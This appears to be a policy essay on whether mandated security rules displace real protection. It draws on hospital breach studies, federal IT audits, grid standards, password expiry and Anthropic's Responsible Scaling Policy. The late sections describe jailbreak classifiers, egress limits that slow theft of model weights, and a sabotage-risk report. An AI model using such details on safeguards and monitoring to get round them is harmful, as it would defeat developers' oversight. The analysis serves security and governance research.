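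An appendix to the study repeats the analysis, measuring investment by the estimated cost of each organisation's security tools. Without the law, each extra unit of investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. With the law, the rate was only about 0.6% lower per unit. But among organisations that had invested nothing, the law was associated with a failure rate 83% lower. The table combines these estimates, setting the failure rate with no law and no investment at 100.

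| Units of investment | Failure rate without the law | Failure rate with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 17 |
| 10 | 66 | 16 |
| 25 | 35 | 15 |
| 49 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 8 | 12 |

Each unit of investment protects less under the law, but organisations with low or moderate investment still have fewer failures with the law than without it. The law is associated with more failures only above 49 units. In a second version of the model, which treats proactive investors separately, their threshold is about five units. The estimate behind this lower threshold is imprecise, but it suggests that the law did much less for organisations that were already trying to prevent breaches.

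The 83% figure is probably too large to be the effect of the law alone. States and years with the law may have differed from the others in ways the model doesn't capture. Hospitals that invest before a breach may also be better managed in general. Kwon and Johnson include a statistical correction for this, but it works only if they described the hospitals' choices correctly.

Investment also had a larger effect when measured across a whole state than within one organisation. This suggests that one hospital's security helps protect others, as supporters of regulation would expect.

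### Meeting a standard

From 2009, the US government offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records. To show they were using the records properly, hospitals attested that they had met "meaningful use" standards, which also covered data protection. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared how breaches changed at hospitals that attested and at matched hospitals that didn't.

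Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders. The early improvement may have stalled because hospitals stopped working on security once they had met the standard, or because they had fixed their easiest problems first.

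The standards promoted electronic records as well as security, so the temporary rise in accidents might come from staff learning to use new record systems. The study can't easily separate the effects of the new records from those of the security measures. Matching also can't account for unobserved differences, such as how seriously a hospital's managers take security. Paying hospitals to meet a standard may also affect them differently from fining them for missing it.

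An earlier survey, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), distinguishes compliance from protection more directly. In telephone interviews, managers at 250 healthcare organisations rated their organisations' compliance with federal and state rules from one to seven. These ratings had no significant association with the number of breaches or their financial impact.

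Audit policies, such as regular reviews of how staff share patient data, were associated with higher compliance ratings, and prevention policies with fewer breaches. Neither was associated with the other outcome. Critics of compliance work would predict this pattern, but having both kinds of policy was more strongly associated with good results than having either alone. The evidence on prevention is thin. Its average adoption score was 0.95 out of 1, so the finding depends on the few organisations that had neglected it. Audits may also uncover breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed.

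Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports that later work by the same researchers found compliance did improve protection among the worst hospitals. Organisations that regularly updated a security plan got far more from their investments. Kroll sells help with data breaches, so it has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that compliance isn't enough. Still, the finding about the worst hospitals fits the 2014 estimates, in which the law helped most where investment was low.

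Britain has reported much larger benefits from Cyber Essentials, a security certificate. The basic certificate requires a company to assess its own use of five types of technical control. A higher level adds independent testing, according to an evaluation by DSIT, the UK's technology ministry. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* states that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their insurance and presents this as proof that the scheme works.

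But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate. Those that applied may already have been unusually careful. Suppose 0.4% of careful companies make a claim each year, compared with 5% of other companies. If the careful companies apply and the others don't, certified companies will be 92% less likely to make a claim, even if certification did nothing to improve their security.

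### Tools that don't become part of daily work

One reason mandated security might protect less well is symbolic adoption, where an organization has a control on paper or in its inventory but doesn't make it part of daily practice. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a sticker advertising a burglar alarm that the house doesn't have. A hospital, for example, might buy software to control access to records but never train staff to use it.

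Angst and colleagues studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They measured security investment by counting how many of ten tools, such as firewalls and fingerprint readers, each hospital used. Hospitals with more tools were more likely to have a breach, even when they compared breaches with the tools hospitals had in earlier years. They suggest that hospitals with many tools may have more data worth stealing, or that publicity about new defences attracts hackers.

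Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups according to how their breach risk changed over time. The risk levelled off after the first year in the first group but kept rising in the second, where it rose faster at hospitals with more security tools. By 2013, the predicted risk in the second group was 38 percentage points higher. They interpret the first group as having made security part of its routines and the second as having adopted it symbolically.

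The researchers had no direct measure of how hospitals used their tools. Because the model formed the groups from the breach records, the difference in breaches can't confirm that one group's adoption was symbolic. The better evidence is that the groups differed in most of the ways the researchers had predicted. Hospitals in the supposedly symbolic group tended to be smaller, older and run for profit, and to belong to smaller hospital chains. But older computers or a lack of money could also explain why such hospitals had more breaches.

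The symbolic group must also have been small. About 2% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the predictions match the records, a group with a risk at least 38 percentage points higher can't contain much more than 5% of hospitals.

The count of breaches is debatable too. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most chains share an electronic index of patients. They counted 515 hospitals with breaches between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had counted 234 from the same databases. HIPAA also applied to hospitals in both groups, so the study by Angst and colleagues can't show that a mandate causes symbolic adoption. It offers a possible reason why tools bought under a mandate might protect less.

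### The encryption exception

Miller and Tucker come closest to testing security adopted for legal reasons. They studied 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, when many states were passing breach-disclosure laws. Some of these laws excused an organisation from notifying anyone if the lost data were encrypted, even if the thief also had the key. This safe harbour gave hospitals a reason, largely unrelated to their own risk of a breach, to install encryption software.

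About 1.9% of hospitals had a publicised breach each year. Hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one, after allowing for differences such as size and other software. Encryption may not have caused the difference, since hospitals with especially valuable data might be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it.

The researchers needed something that changed hospitals' use of encryption without otherwise changing their risk. They used the legal exception because legislators wrote these laws mainly with banks and shops in mind. In states with a blanket exception, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states whose laws had no such exception, it rose from 50% to 54%.

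Using this difference, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the annual probability of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) among hospitals that adopted it because of the exception. The simple comparison gave 0.4 points. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals may install encryption less thoroughly when they do it for a legal advantage, but the simple comparison may also have been too low for other reasons.

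The increase came mainly from fraud and lost equipment. The increase in fraud was statistically clear in both analyses, but the increase in lost equipment was clear only in the simple comparison. Neither analysis found a clear change in theft.

Miller and Tucker suggest that encryption made people careless. Staff may take less care of a laptop if they think nobody else can read it, and managers may stop checking who has access to records. The researchers compare this to the theory that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts. In Detroit, a thief stole a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the laptop. Encryption also does not stop a dishonest employee who has permission to read the files.

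Several checks support the use of the legal exception. Before the laws passed, hospitals in states that later adopted one had breaches about as often as hospitals elsewhere. In states that fully exempted hospitals from their notification laws, the encryption exception did not increase adoption, as we would expect if it was the reason for adoption elsewhere. The main result also held without the 39 cases that had become public through official state databases.

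The biggest weakness is that a publicised loss may not harm anyone. A thief who steals an encrypted laptop without the password can't read the data on it, so encryption could reduce the harm to patients even while publicised losses increase. All nine breaches whose records mentioned a lawsuit happened at hospitals with encryption, which hints that some of the losses did cause harm. But nine cases are very few, and the whole study included only about 64 cases of fraud.

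Volunteers compiled the breach records from news reports and requests to state governments, so the records omit losses that never became public. The survey of hospitals' tools recorded whether a hospital used encryption, but not how much of its data was encrypted. Some of the data lost by hospitals that used encryption may therefore have been unencrypted.

A later study of identity theft supports the worry about the exception. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that passed a law with a weighted combination of other states chosen to match its earlier rate of identity-theft reports. Laws that applied notification duties to encrypted data reduced those reports by about 10%. Identity theft is a harm to the public, so this measure avoids the main weakness of counting publicised losses. But reports can also fall because people who are warned protect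 themselves, even if companies' security stays the same.

### Newer studies of breach laws

Kesari also found that a law's effect depended on what it required, and that more disclosure didn't always mean better protection. A duty to notify state regulators reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%, compared with 3% to 5% for the basic duty to notify customers. But reports rose by about 5% when laws made companies disclose breaches they considered low-risk.

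Studies disagree on whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019. Identity theft fell in the early years, but not over the whole period. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) found that individual companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Companies covered by a law were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

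A notification law brings hidden breaches into the open, which complicates both studies. If the true number of breaches falls by 20% but the share that becomes public rises from 50% to 63%, the public count barely changes. The added disclosure could hide a real improvement, but it can't easily create a false one. The study that found a fall is therefore somewhat harder to explain away, and its evidence on executives and IT controls suggests how companies might have reduced breaches.

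European evidence is weaker. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), on the EU's data protection law, argues that notification duties encourage better security, but acknowledges that their effect is hard to separate from that of the law's other requirements.

### A lottery for workplace inspections

The evidence on enforcement is stronger in workplace safety because regulators have chosen some inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that it hadn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

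Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has gone wrong. Suppose a factory normally has five injuries a year but happens to have ten, which prompts an inspection. If it has five again the next year, the inspection appears to have halved the injuries, though they would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing inspected and uninspected factories in a single year makes inspections look less effective than they are, because the inspected factories are more dangerous to begin with. A lottery avoids both errors because chance alone decides which workplaces inspectors visit.

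Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, also pointed out that inspectors often tell companies to keep better injury records, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change a company's reasons for recording those. Security researchers have no equally good substitute for records of breaches.

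In the Californian study, the researchers didn't have the state's list of workplaces eligible for the lottery, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason, but noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

A larger study used a federal lottery covering 13,251 dangerous workplaces. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, just short of statistical significance. The reduction was about 4% at workplaces that inspectors visited, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger reduction, 9% over five years, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The estimates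 may differ partly because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been selected, which makes the effect look smaller unless researchers adjust for it.

The fall in injuries at inspected workplaces shows that companies can respond to enforcement with real improvements. It is also evidence against some kinds of displacement, because total injuries should not have fallen if managers had fixed the hazards that inspectors noticed and neglected others equally dangerous. But every workplace in the study was already subject to the safety rules, so the lottery tested the effect of inspections, not of the rules themselves.

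A similar experiment would be much harder in security. Among 409 hospitals with a 1.9% annual risk of a publicised breach, we would expect about eight breaches a year. A 9% reduction would prevent less than one breach a year, too few to distinguish from chance. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so researchers would have to measure something more frequent than breaches, such as how often a red team succeeds. Attackers, unlike workplace hazards, can also adapt to an inspection by looking for whatever the inspector missed.

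### What less protection per dollar means

Mandated spending could protect less per dollar than voluntary spending even if companies used both equally well, because it is often added after voluntary spending has fixed the worst weaknesses. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, the spending a rule would add protects much less per dollar than the company's voluntary spending, but still halves the remaining risk.

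A rule reduces protection if less effective mandated spending replaces voluntary spending. Kwon and Johnson estimate that each voluntary unit cuts the failure rate by about 4% and each mandated unit by 0.6%. At those rates, ignoring any separate benefit of the law, ten voluntary units reduce failures by about 34%. Adding ten mandated units raises the reduction to about 38%, while replacing the voluntary units with ten mandated ones lowers it to about 6%.

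A low return on mandated spending can therefore mean either more or less protection overall. To tell which, researchers need to know what the organisation stopped doing, and the hospital studies didn't measure that. The studies also can't show whether the extra protection is worth its cost, because that depends on how much harm a breach would do.

The hospital results suggest that a mandate helps most at organisations that have neglected security. A frontier developer with a strong security team would probably gain less, and could become less secure if the mandate takes its engineers away from more useful work. A newer developer with few defences might become much more secure even if it uses the required tools badly.

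## When a required control draws effort away from the real risk

The history of a rule can sometimes show what people neglected in order to comply with it, which budgets and breach counts can't. Critics predict that rules pull attention towards whatever an inspector can check, as in the multitasking model. Five well-known cases seem to support this prediction, but they differ in what went wrong. A regulator may be wrong to regulate at all, wrong to prescribe a particular method, or too slow to change a method that used to make sense.

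### Security studies every three years

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made US federal agencies responsible for protecting their information. Agencies then studied the defences of each major system every three years, in a process called certification and accreditation. These studies cost about $1.3 billion a year by 2009, according to Senator Thomas Carper, who chaired the hearing published as *More Security, Less Waste* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010).

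John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, brought binders to the hearing that held about 2,000 pages on a single system. The next edition would take eight months to produce. Over six years, State had spent $133 million on 95,000 pages about 150 systems, or roughly $1,400 a page. He considered the studies accurate but said they were out of date within days.

They also took up a lot of staff time. The first round, from May 2003 to September 2004, required a team of 155, many of them on loan from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2005). That bureau also monitors State's networks and responds to break-ins. If the people on loan came from its monitoring or response teams, the studies directly displaced security work.

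Gregory Wilshusen of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, told the Senate committee that agencies mostly measured whether they had a control, not how well it worked. They did so because the White House budget office asked for those measures. Despite the paperwork, the State Department received four Fs and a D- in its first five years under the law, according to Route Fifty's *State at odds with GAO over its pioneering security system* (2011).

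In 2008, the State Department began to score its computers continuously. Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, explains that software scanned every computer and server on the network at least every 36 hours. Each flaw carried up to ten points until the local team fixed it. The system updated the list of the most urgent problems daily, and senior managers received a monthly grade for their part of the organisation. Within a year, the total score had fallen by about 90%. The department then decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn.

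The scores covered weaknesses that attackers could exploit. When the State Department hired people to break into its systems, 80% of the successful attacks relied on flaws already listed in a public database. Streufert also said that the new system had cut certification costs by more than 60%, Route Fifty reports.

But GAO's *Information Security* (2011) gives reasons to doubt that State's risk fell by 90%. The programme scored only Windows computers, not routers, firewalls or databases, and focused on weaknesses for which data were readily available. In the summer of 2010, only 7% of the weekly scans GAO examined reached every Windows computer at a site, while 28% reached fewer than 40% of them. A site's score could also fall without anyone fixing a flaw, because State adjusted scores for fairness and sometimes transferred points to another office.

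The grades became a target in their own right. One official told GAO that the grades helped in deciding whether to fix flaws or do other work, and that any grade below an A was a signal to fix flaws. If the scored flaws made up half of State's total risk, cutting them by 90% would have cut the total by 45%, or by less if staff neglected the other risks. State replied that securing every area was "impossible and impracticable", as quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011).

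Even so, GAO concluded that State was finding and fixing flaws faster than before. Of the 20 officials in its survey who had changed how they installed patches, 16 said the scoring system had influenced them. The improvement was probably real, though smaller than the headline figure.

State introduced scoring without any change to the law, so regulation itself can't have been the problem. Streufert called the law "game-changing" and warned the senators that the worst mistake would be to do less than agencies were already doing. The main problem was that the government kept using a reporting method after automated scanning had made better information available. The model reports required by the EU's Code of Practice could become outdated in the same way, since a developer may change its safeguards many times between six-monthly updates.

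### Utilities that chose what to protect

US electricity companies have had mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2008, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first set. A company listed its critical assets, such as large power stations, and had to protect the computers essential to running them. If it left an asset off the list, it had no duty to protect that asset's computers. Companies used their own methods to draw up the list, and McClelland (2009), a FERC official, counted this among the "significant gaps in protection".

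Some companies apparently changed their equipment to avoid the standards. The standards covered computers that communicated through routable protocols, such as the internet protocol, which can carry messages from one network to another. According to a March 2009 post in a mailing-list archive kept by OASIS, a technical standards organisation, many utilities had been removing internet-protocol connections from transmission equipment to avoid compliance.

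This is one commentator's account, and the change may not always have made the grid less secure. A device without a network connection is harder to attack remotely but also harder to monitor and patch. The worry is that companies chose equipment based on the limits of a rule instead of the threat.

FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) replaced the companies' own methods with 17 uniform criteria. For example, any power plant with a capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts would count as critical. The criteria would have raised the number of control centres on the list from 425 to 553, or from about 57% to 74% of all control centres. FERC approved a further revision before this version took effect, but kept the idea of uniform criteria.

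Two utilities objected that size was a poor measure of importance and that companies would have to protect facilities that mattered little. FERC accepted the thresholds because they would protect more of the control centres that clearly needed it. But a fixed threshold creates a new loophole, because a plant just below 1,500 megawatts doesn't meet that criterion.

The grid operator MISO warned that owners might shut down essential generating units to keep them from becoming critical assets. It was describing an incentive, not shutdowns that had already happened. FERC disagreed, pointing out that owners could apply to recover their compliance costs and that MISO could pay them to keep units running.

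Regulators were still extending the standards to smaller systems in 2026. A rule by FERC (2026) adds protections for "low impact" systems that outsiders can reach through routable connections. Companies must verify remote users' identities, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious messages. According to the version FERC published in the Federal Register, the purpose is to prevent a coordinated attack through many small systems. A utility can still avoid these duties by removing the connection, but this time that would also remove the route the rule is meant to protect.

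The original problem here was that companies had too much discretion, which a more prescriptive rule remedied. This counts against the view that regulators can prevent displacement simply by letting companies decide what to protect. The thresholds in AI laws could also encourage developers to avoid them. A developer might stop training just below 10^26 operations so that the California and New York laws don't apply, even if its model was nearly as dangerous as one above the threshold.

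The grid standards also affect how companies rank threats. Alrich (2017), who writes about the standards, argues that utilities deal with the risk of breaking a rule before spending much on other cyber risks, because a fine would damage their reputation and their requests to raise prices. Alrich adds that some of the money spent on compliance goes only to proving it. This is the usual displacement argument. Alrich knows the industry well but is giving an opinion and has not measured the effect.

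Studies of the standards as a whole are more favourable. *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (Clark-Ginsberg, 2019), from a project funded by a US research institute on critical infrastructure, found that the standards reduced many cyber risks but may have worsened some. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?* says they have made the grid much more secure, but warns that their growing problems could eventually make them seem more harmful than useful.

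One of those problems may be how long the standards take to update. Virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers, was already common when FERC received a request in July 2024 to approve revisions that accommodate it. According to LexBlog, FERC approved the revisions in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, almost four years after the request.

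In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC agrees that virtualization could make the grid more reliable, and lets each company decide whether to use it. But FERC was also concerned about new wording that ties some duties to what a company's system can do. A regulator that relaxes an outdated requirement has to avoid creating another way around the rule.

### Certified software with known flaws

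US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic software that has passed tests in an approved laboratory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency. Poor encryption can look exactly like good encryption to a buyer, so there is a strong case for independent tests.

A certificate covers only a particular version of the software. If someone finds a security flaw, the supplier can write a patch within days, but the patched version needs its own approval. Until it is approved, a cloud company with government customers has to choose between certified software with a known flaw and patched software without a certificate. A company that fears losing its government contracts may keep the flawed version.

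Compliance and security clearly conflict here, though the harm is hard to measure. An unpatched flaw may be impossible to exploit in a particular product, and few companies would announce that certification had delayed their repairs. The burden also falls unevenly. A large supplier can maintain one version for the government and a newer one for everybody else, which protects its other customers but adds work for its engineers.

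In 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, relaxed a policy that had penalised repairs to certified software. Cloud companies now have more room to install security updates before the updated version has its own certificate. They still have to start from software that has been through the certification process, which includes independent tests.

The fault was tying the proof of security to software that wasn't supposed to change. An AI rule could repeat it by requiring a full new assessment before a developer could change an approved safeguard. A developer might then have a fix for a jailbreak within a day of its discovery but wait weeks for permission to use it. Some fixes introduce new flaws, though, so a rule that allows emergency repairs could still require tests afterwards.

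### Passwords that expire

For many years, organisations made people choose a new password every two or three months. The aim was to lock out a thief who had stolen the old one. State's scoring system included this requirement, and the points listed by GAO show how much weight it could have:

| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| Missing low-risk patch | 3 |
| Missing critical patch | 10 |
| Password 10 days past its 60-day limit | 10 |
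| Password 30 days past its limit | 30 |
| No record of the last password change | 200 |

Keeping a strong password for 90 days could therefore add as many points as missing three critical patches. An administrator trying to improve a site's grade would have had good reason to deal with the password first.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether expiry achieved its aim in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. The University of North Carolina, which made people change their passwords every three months, gave them a series of scrambled passwords for each of a set of old accounts. The researchers recovered as many as they could and studied how people had turned one password into the next, for example by adding one to a number at the end.

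The researchers then tried to guess later passwords from earlier ones in more than 7,700 accounts. For 17% of the accounts, an attacker who knew an old password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts. An attacker who also had the file of scrambled passwords could test guesses much faster and find 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

The experiment could use only accounts for which the researchers had recovered an earlier password, so it probably overrepresented people with weak or predictable passwords. Expiry also locked out the simulated attacker in many cases. The study therefore shows that expiry had some benefit, but much less than people assumed when they adopted the rule.

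The time spent changing passwords was also easy to overlook because it was mostly users' time. If each of the 70,000 users on State's network spent five minutes on a new password six times a year, the total would be 35,000 hours, or the working time of about 20 people. Few of those hours would have come from the security team, but staff also have to help people who forget their new passwords.

In 2017 NIST reversed its position, advising organisations not to require regular password changes but to insist on one if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. In 2025 it prohibited organisations that follow its standard from requiring regular changes. The first reversal came seven years after the experiment, and some other standards kept password expiry for longer.

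The mistake here was to require a method without checking whether it worked, and then to keep requiring it after researchers had checked. This case also has the best evidence, because the researchers measured whether the control stopped the attack it was meant to stop. Red teams can test AI safeguards in much the same way.

### The Three Mile Island commission

The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. Much of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped.

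In October 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the industry and its regulator had concentrated on large, sudden leaks, which featured heavily in the safety rules. They had paid less attention to small leaks, which were more likely and developed slowly enough for operators to make things worse. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident, but the lessons never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

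The commission said the rules had become so long and complex that they could be a "negative factor" in nuclear safety. Companies and regulators put immense effort into showing compliance and had come to equate it with safety. The commission called instead for "an absorbing concern with safety".

This is the most authoritative statement of the displacement argument, but the accident had many causes, including poor training and a confusing control room. The commission couldn't show that companies with fewer rules would have spent the time saved on small leaks rather than on producing more electricity.

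The commission recommended reorganising the regulator rather than leaving safety to the industry, and it also called on companies to set and police their own standards of excellence. The industry founded an institute that inspects plants and compares them with the best performers, while the regulator added many new requirements. The commission thought the fault lay in rules that had grown very detailed but neglected the people who ran the plants.

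### Why failures fill the record

These cases are famous because something went wrong. When a control works, it usually prevents a break-in, which leaves no incident to investigate. Suppose that 10 out of 100 rules do more harm than good, and that writers describe 80% of the harmful rules but only 5% of the useful ones. Readers would then find about eight accounts of failure and four or five of success, so nearly two-thirds of the published cases would be failures even though 90% of the rules had worked.

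In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies, the same ones that filled binders with security studies, to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days of learning about them. The department scanned the systems itself, so an agency couldn't comply just by writing a policy. In 2019 the department shortened the limit to 15 days.

GAO concluded in a 2020 review that the Department of Homeland Security's directives had strengthened federal cybersecurity, although agencies didn't always meet the deadlines. The review had no comparison group, and some agencies may have postponed work on their internal systems to finish in time. But patching a known flaw is itself security work, and the State Department's tests had shown how often such flaws let attackers in.

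Success stories have biases too, and the people telling this one had a stake in the programme. Streufert ran it, and Carper was promoting a bill that would have made other agencies follow it. GAO had no such stake, so its doubts about the scores carry more weight than the chart at the hearing where senators praised the results.

Some failures also go unreported. A utility that removes a network connection to avoid a rule has no reason to announce it, and a cloud company is unlikely to publicize a delayed patch. Famous cases can therefore show how displacement happens, but we can't estimate its frequency by counting them.

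## What happened inside AI companies

The most detailed evidence on how a rule changes work inside an AI company comes from rules that companies set for themselves. Anthropic has published the most about its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research institute GovAI, says the policy was the first safety framework from a frontier developer and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

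The evidence from a company's own policy applies only partly to law, because the company can rewrite the policy and pays no fine for breaking it. But the policy placed public demands on specialists who were in short supply, and one of the people in charge of it has described how the specialists responded.

### Safeguards tied to thresholds

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company couldn't do so in time, it would pause training and release. ASL-3 had one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing the theft of model weights, and Anthropic put both into effect in May 2025. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

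In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which no longer promised a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal account of how the old policy had affected the company's priorities. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025.

### How jailbreak defences won priority

Karnofsky's clearest example of success is resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block those that would help with chemical or biological weapons. Under plans Anthropic published in October 2024, one classifier would update its score while the main model was still writing, so it could stop an answer partway through. A cheap model would also scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. When someone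 found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

According to Karnofsky, researchers gave this work priority largely because of the policy. Many other employees then had to help. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure partner companies offering Anthropic's models used the same checks. These people had different managers and other urgent work. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments to coordinate them.

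Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. He is right to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the comparison rests on his own judgement. Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with stronger safeguards and says it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Neither account gives a budget or staff numbers.

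Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The classifiers give strong protection on a few dangerous topics, but the same work might have given moderate protection on many more. A rule that clearly increases one kind of security can therefore still displace another.

Some of the paperwork was useful. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it thought it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. Later, when colleagues wanted to loosen a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

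### Limits on outgoing data

The policy's effect on defences against theft was more mixed. Karnofsky says it led Anthropic to expand its security capacity faster. But much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, known as egress bandwidth controls. Model weights are very large files, so a low limit makes them slow to steal and gives the security team time to notice.

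Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief who can send out one gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte per second would stretch the theft to almost 12 days. But a 50-megabyte file of training methods would still get out in less than a minute, and the limit wouldn't stop an intruder from tampering with the model where it is.

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic lists these limits alongside controls on what software employees' computers can run and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Karnofsky worries that the emphasis on weights led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks.

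Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 covered ordinary security. They described 17 groups of security measures, including automatic patching of employees' computers, an inventory of all software in use and regular checks for badly configured cloud services. The 17 groups did not include limits on outgoing data. If Anthropic did neglect ordinary security, it probably did so by putting other work first, since ordinary security was already in its plans. This fits the multitasking argument if managers can show progress on one prominent measure more easily than on dozens of small ones.

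This isn't necessarily crowding out, however. The policy also increased Anthropic's total security capacity, so ordinary security may have received a smaller share of the effort but still more effort than it would have without the policy. Karnofsky presents the neglect as a worry and gives no figures from before and after the policy.

Employees also disagreed about whether the standard required stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

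Karnofsky thinks the company probably met this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, one of its biggest security projects went beyond what the policy ended up requiring. He still considers the project a reasonable, though debatable, use of effort.

### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Staff generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years, but Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. According to him, the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared, and staff could either pursue long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

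If they had concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the policy would have required the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he is an employee, so his assurance is weak evidence.

Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and Karnofsky wrote nine months later that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In February 2026, however, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for such models whether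 or not they crossed the threshold.

If the policy made the company less honest about what its models could do, it could weaken protection without taking any time from engineers. Surveys of how security teams spend their time would miss this effect. Laws can also give companies a reason to be less honest. Under the EU Code, for example, the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

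Deadlines caused smaller problems. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

Karnofsky concludes that a safety target works best if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that the work remains worthwhile if circumstances change or other threats prove more important. The jailbreak target was ambitious and proved achievable. The security standard was either undemanding or out of reach, depending on how staff read it. Karnofsky adds that the employees who care most about safety often do much of the work these policies create, which can divert them from more important tasks.

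This is the most direct testimony of displacement from a frontier developer, but it is one employee's view of one company. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so he had a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults, but he accepts some of the blame for the emphasis on model weights. Anthropic's official announcement doesn't mention any neglect of ordinary security. Anthropic's employees may also take a safety policy more seriously than employees elsewhere would, which could increase both its benefits and its distortions.

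### What version 3 gave up

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It presents stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals with target dates. Every three to six months, it reports on the overall risk from its models.

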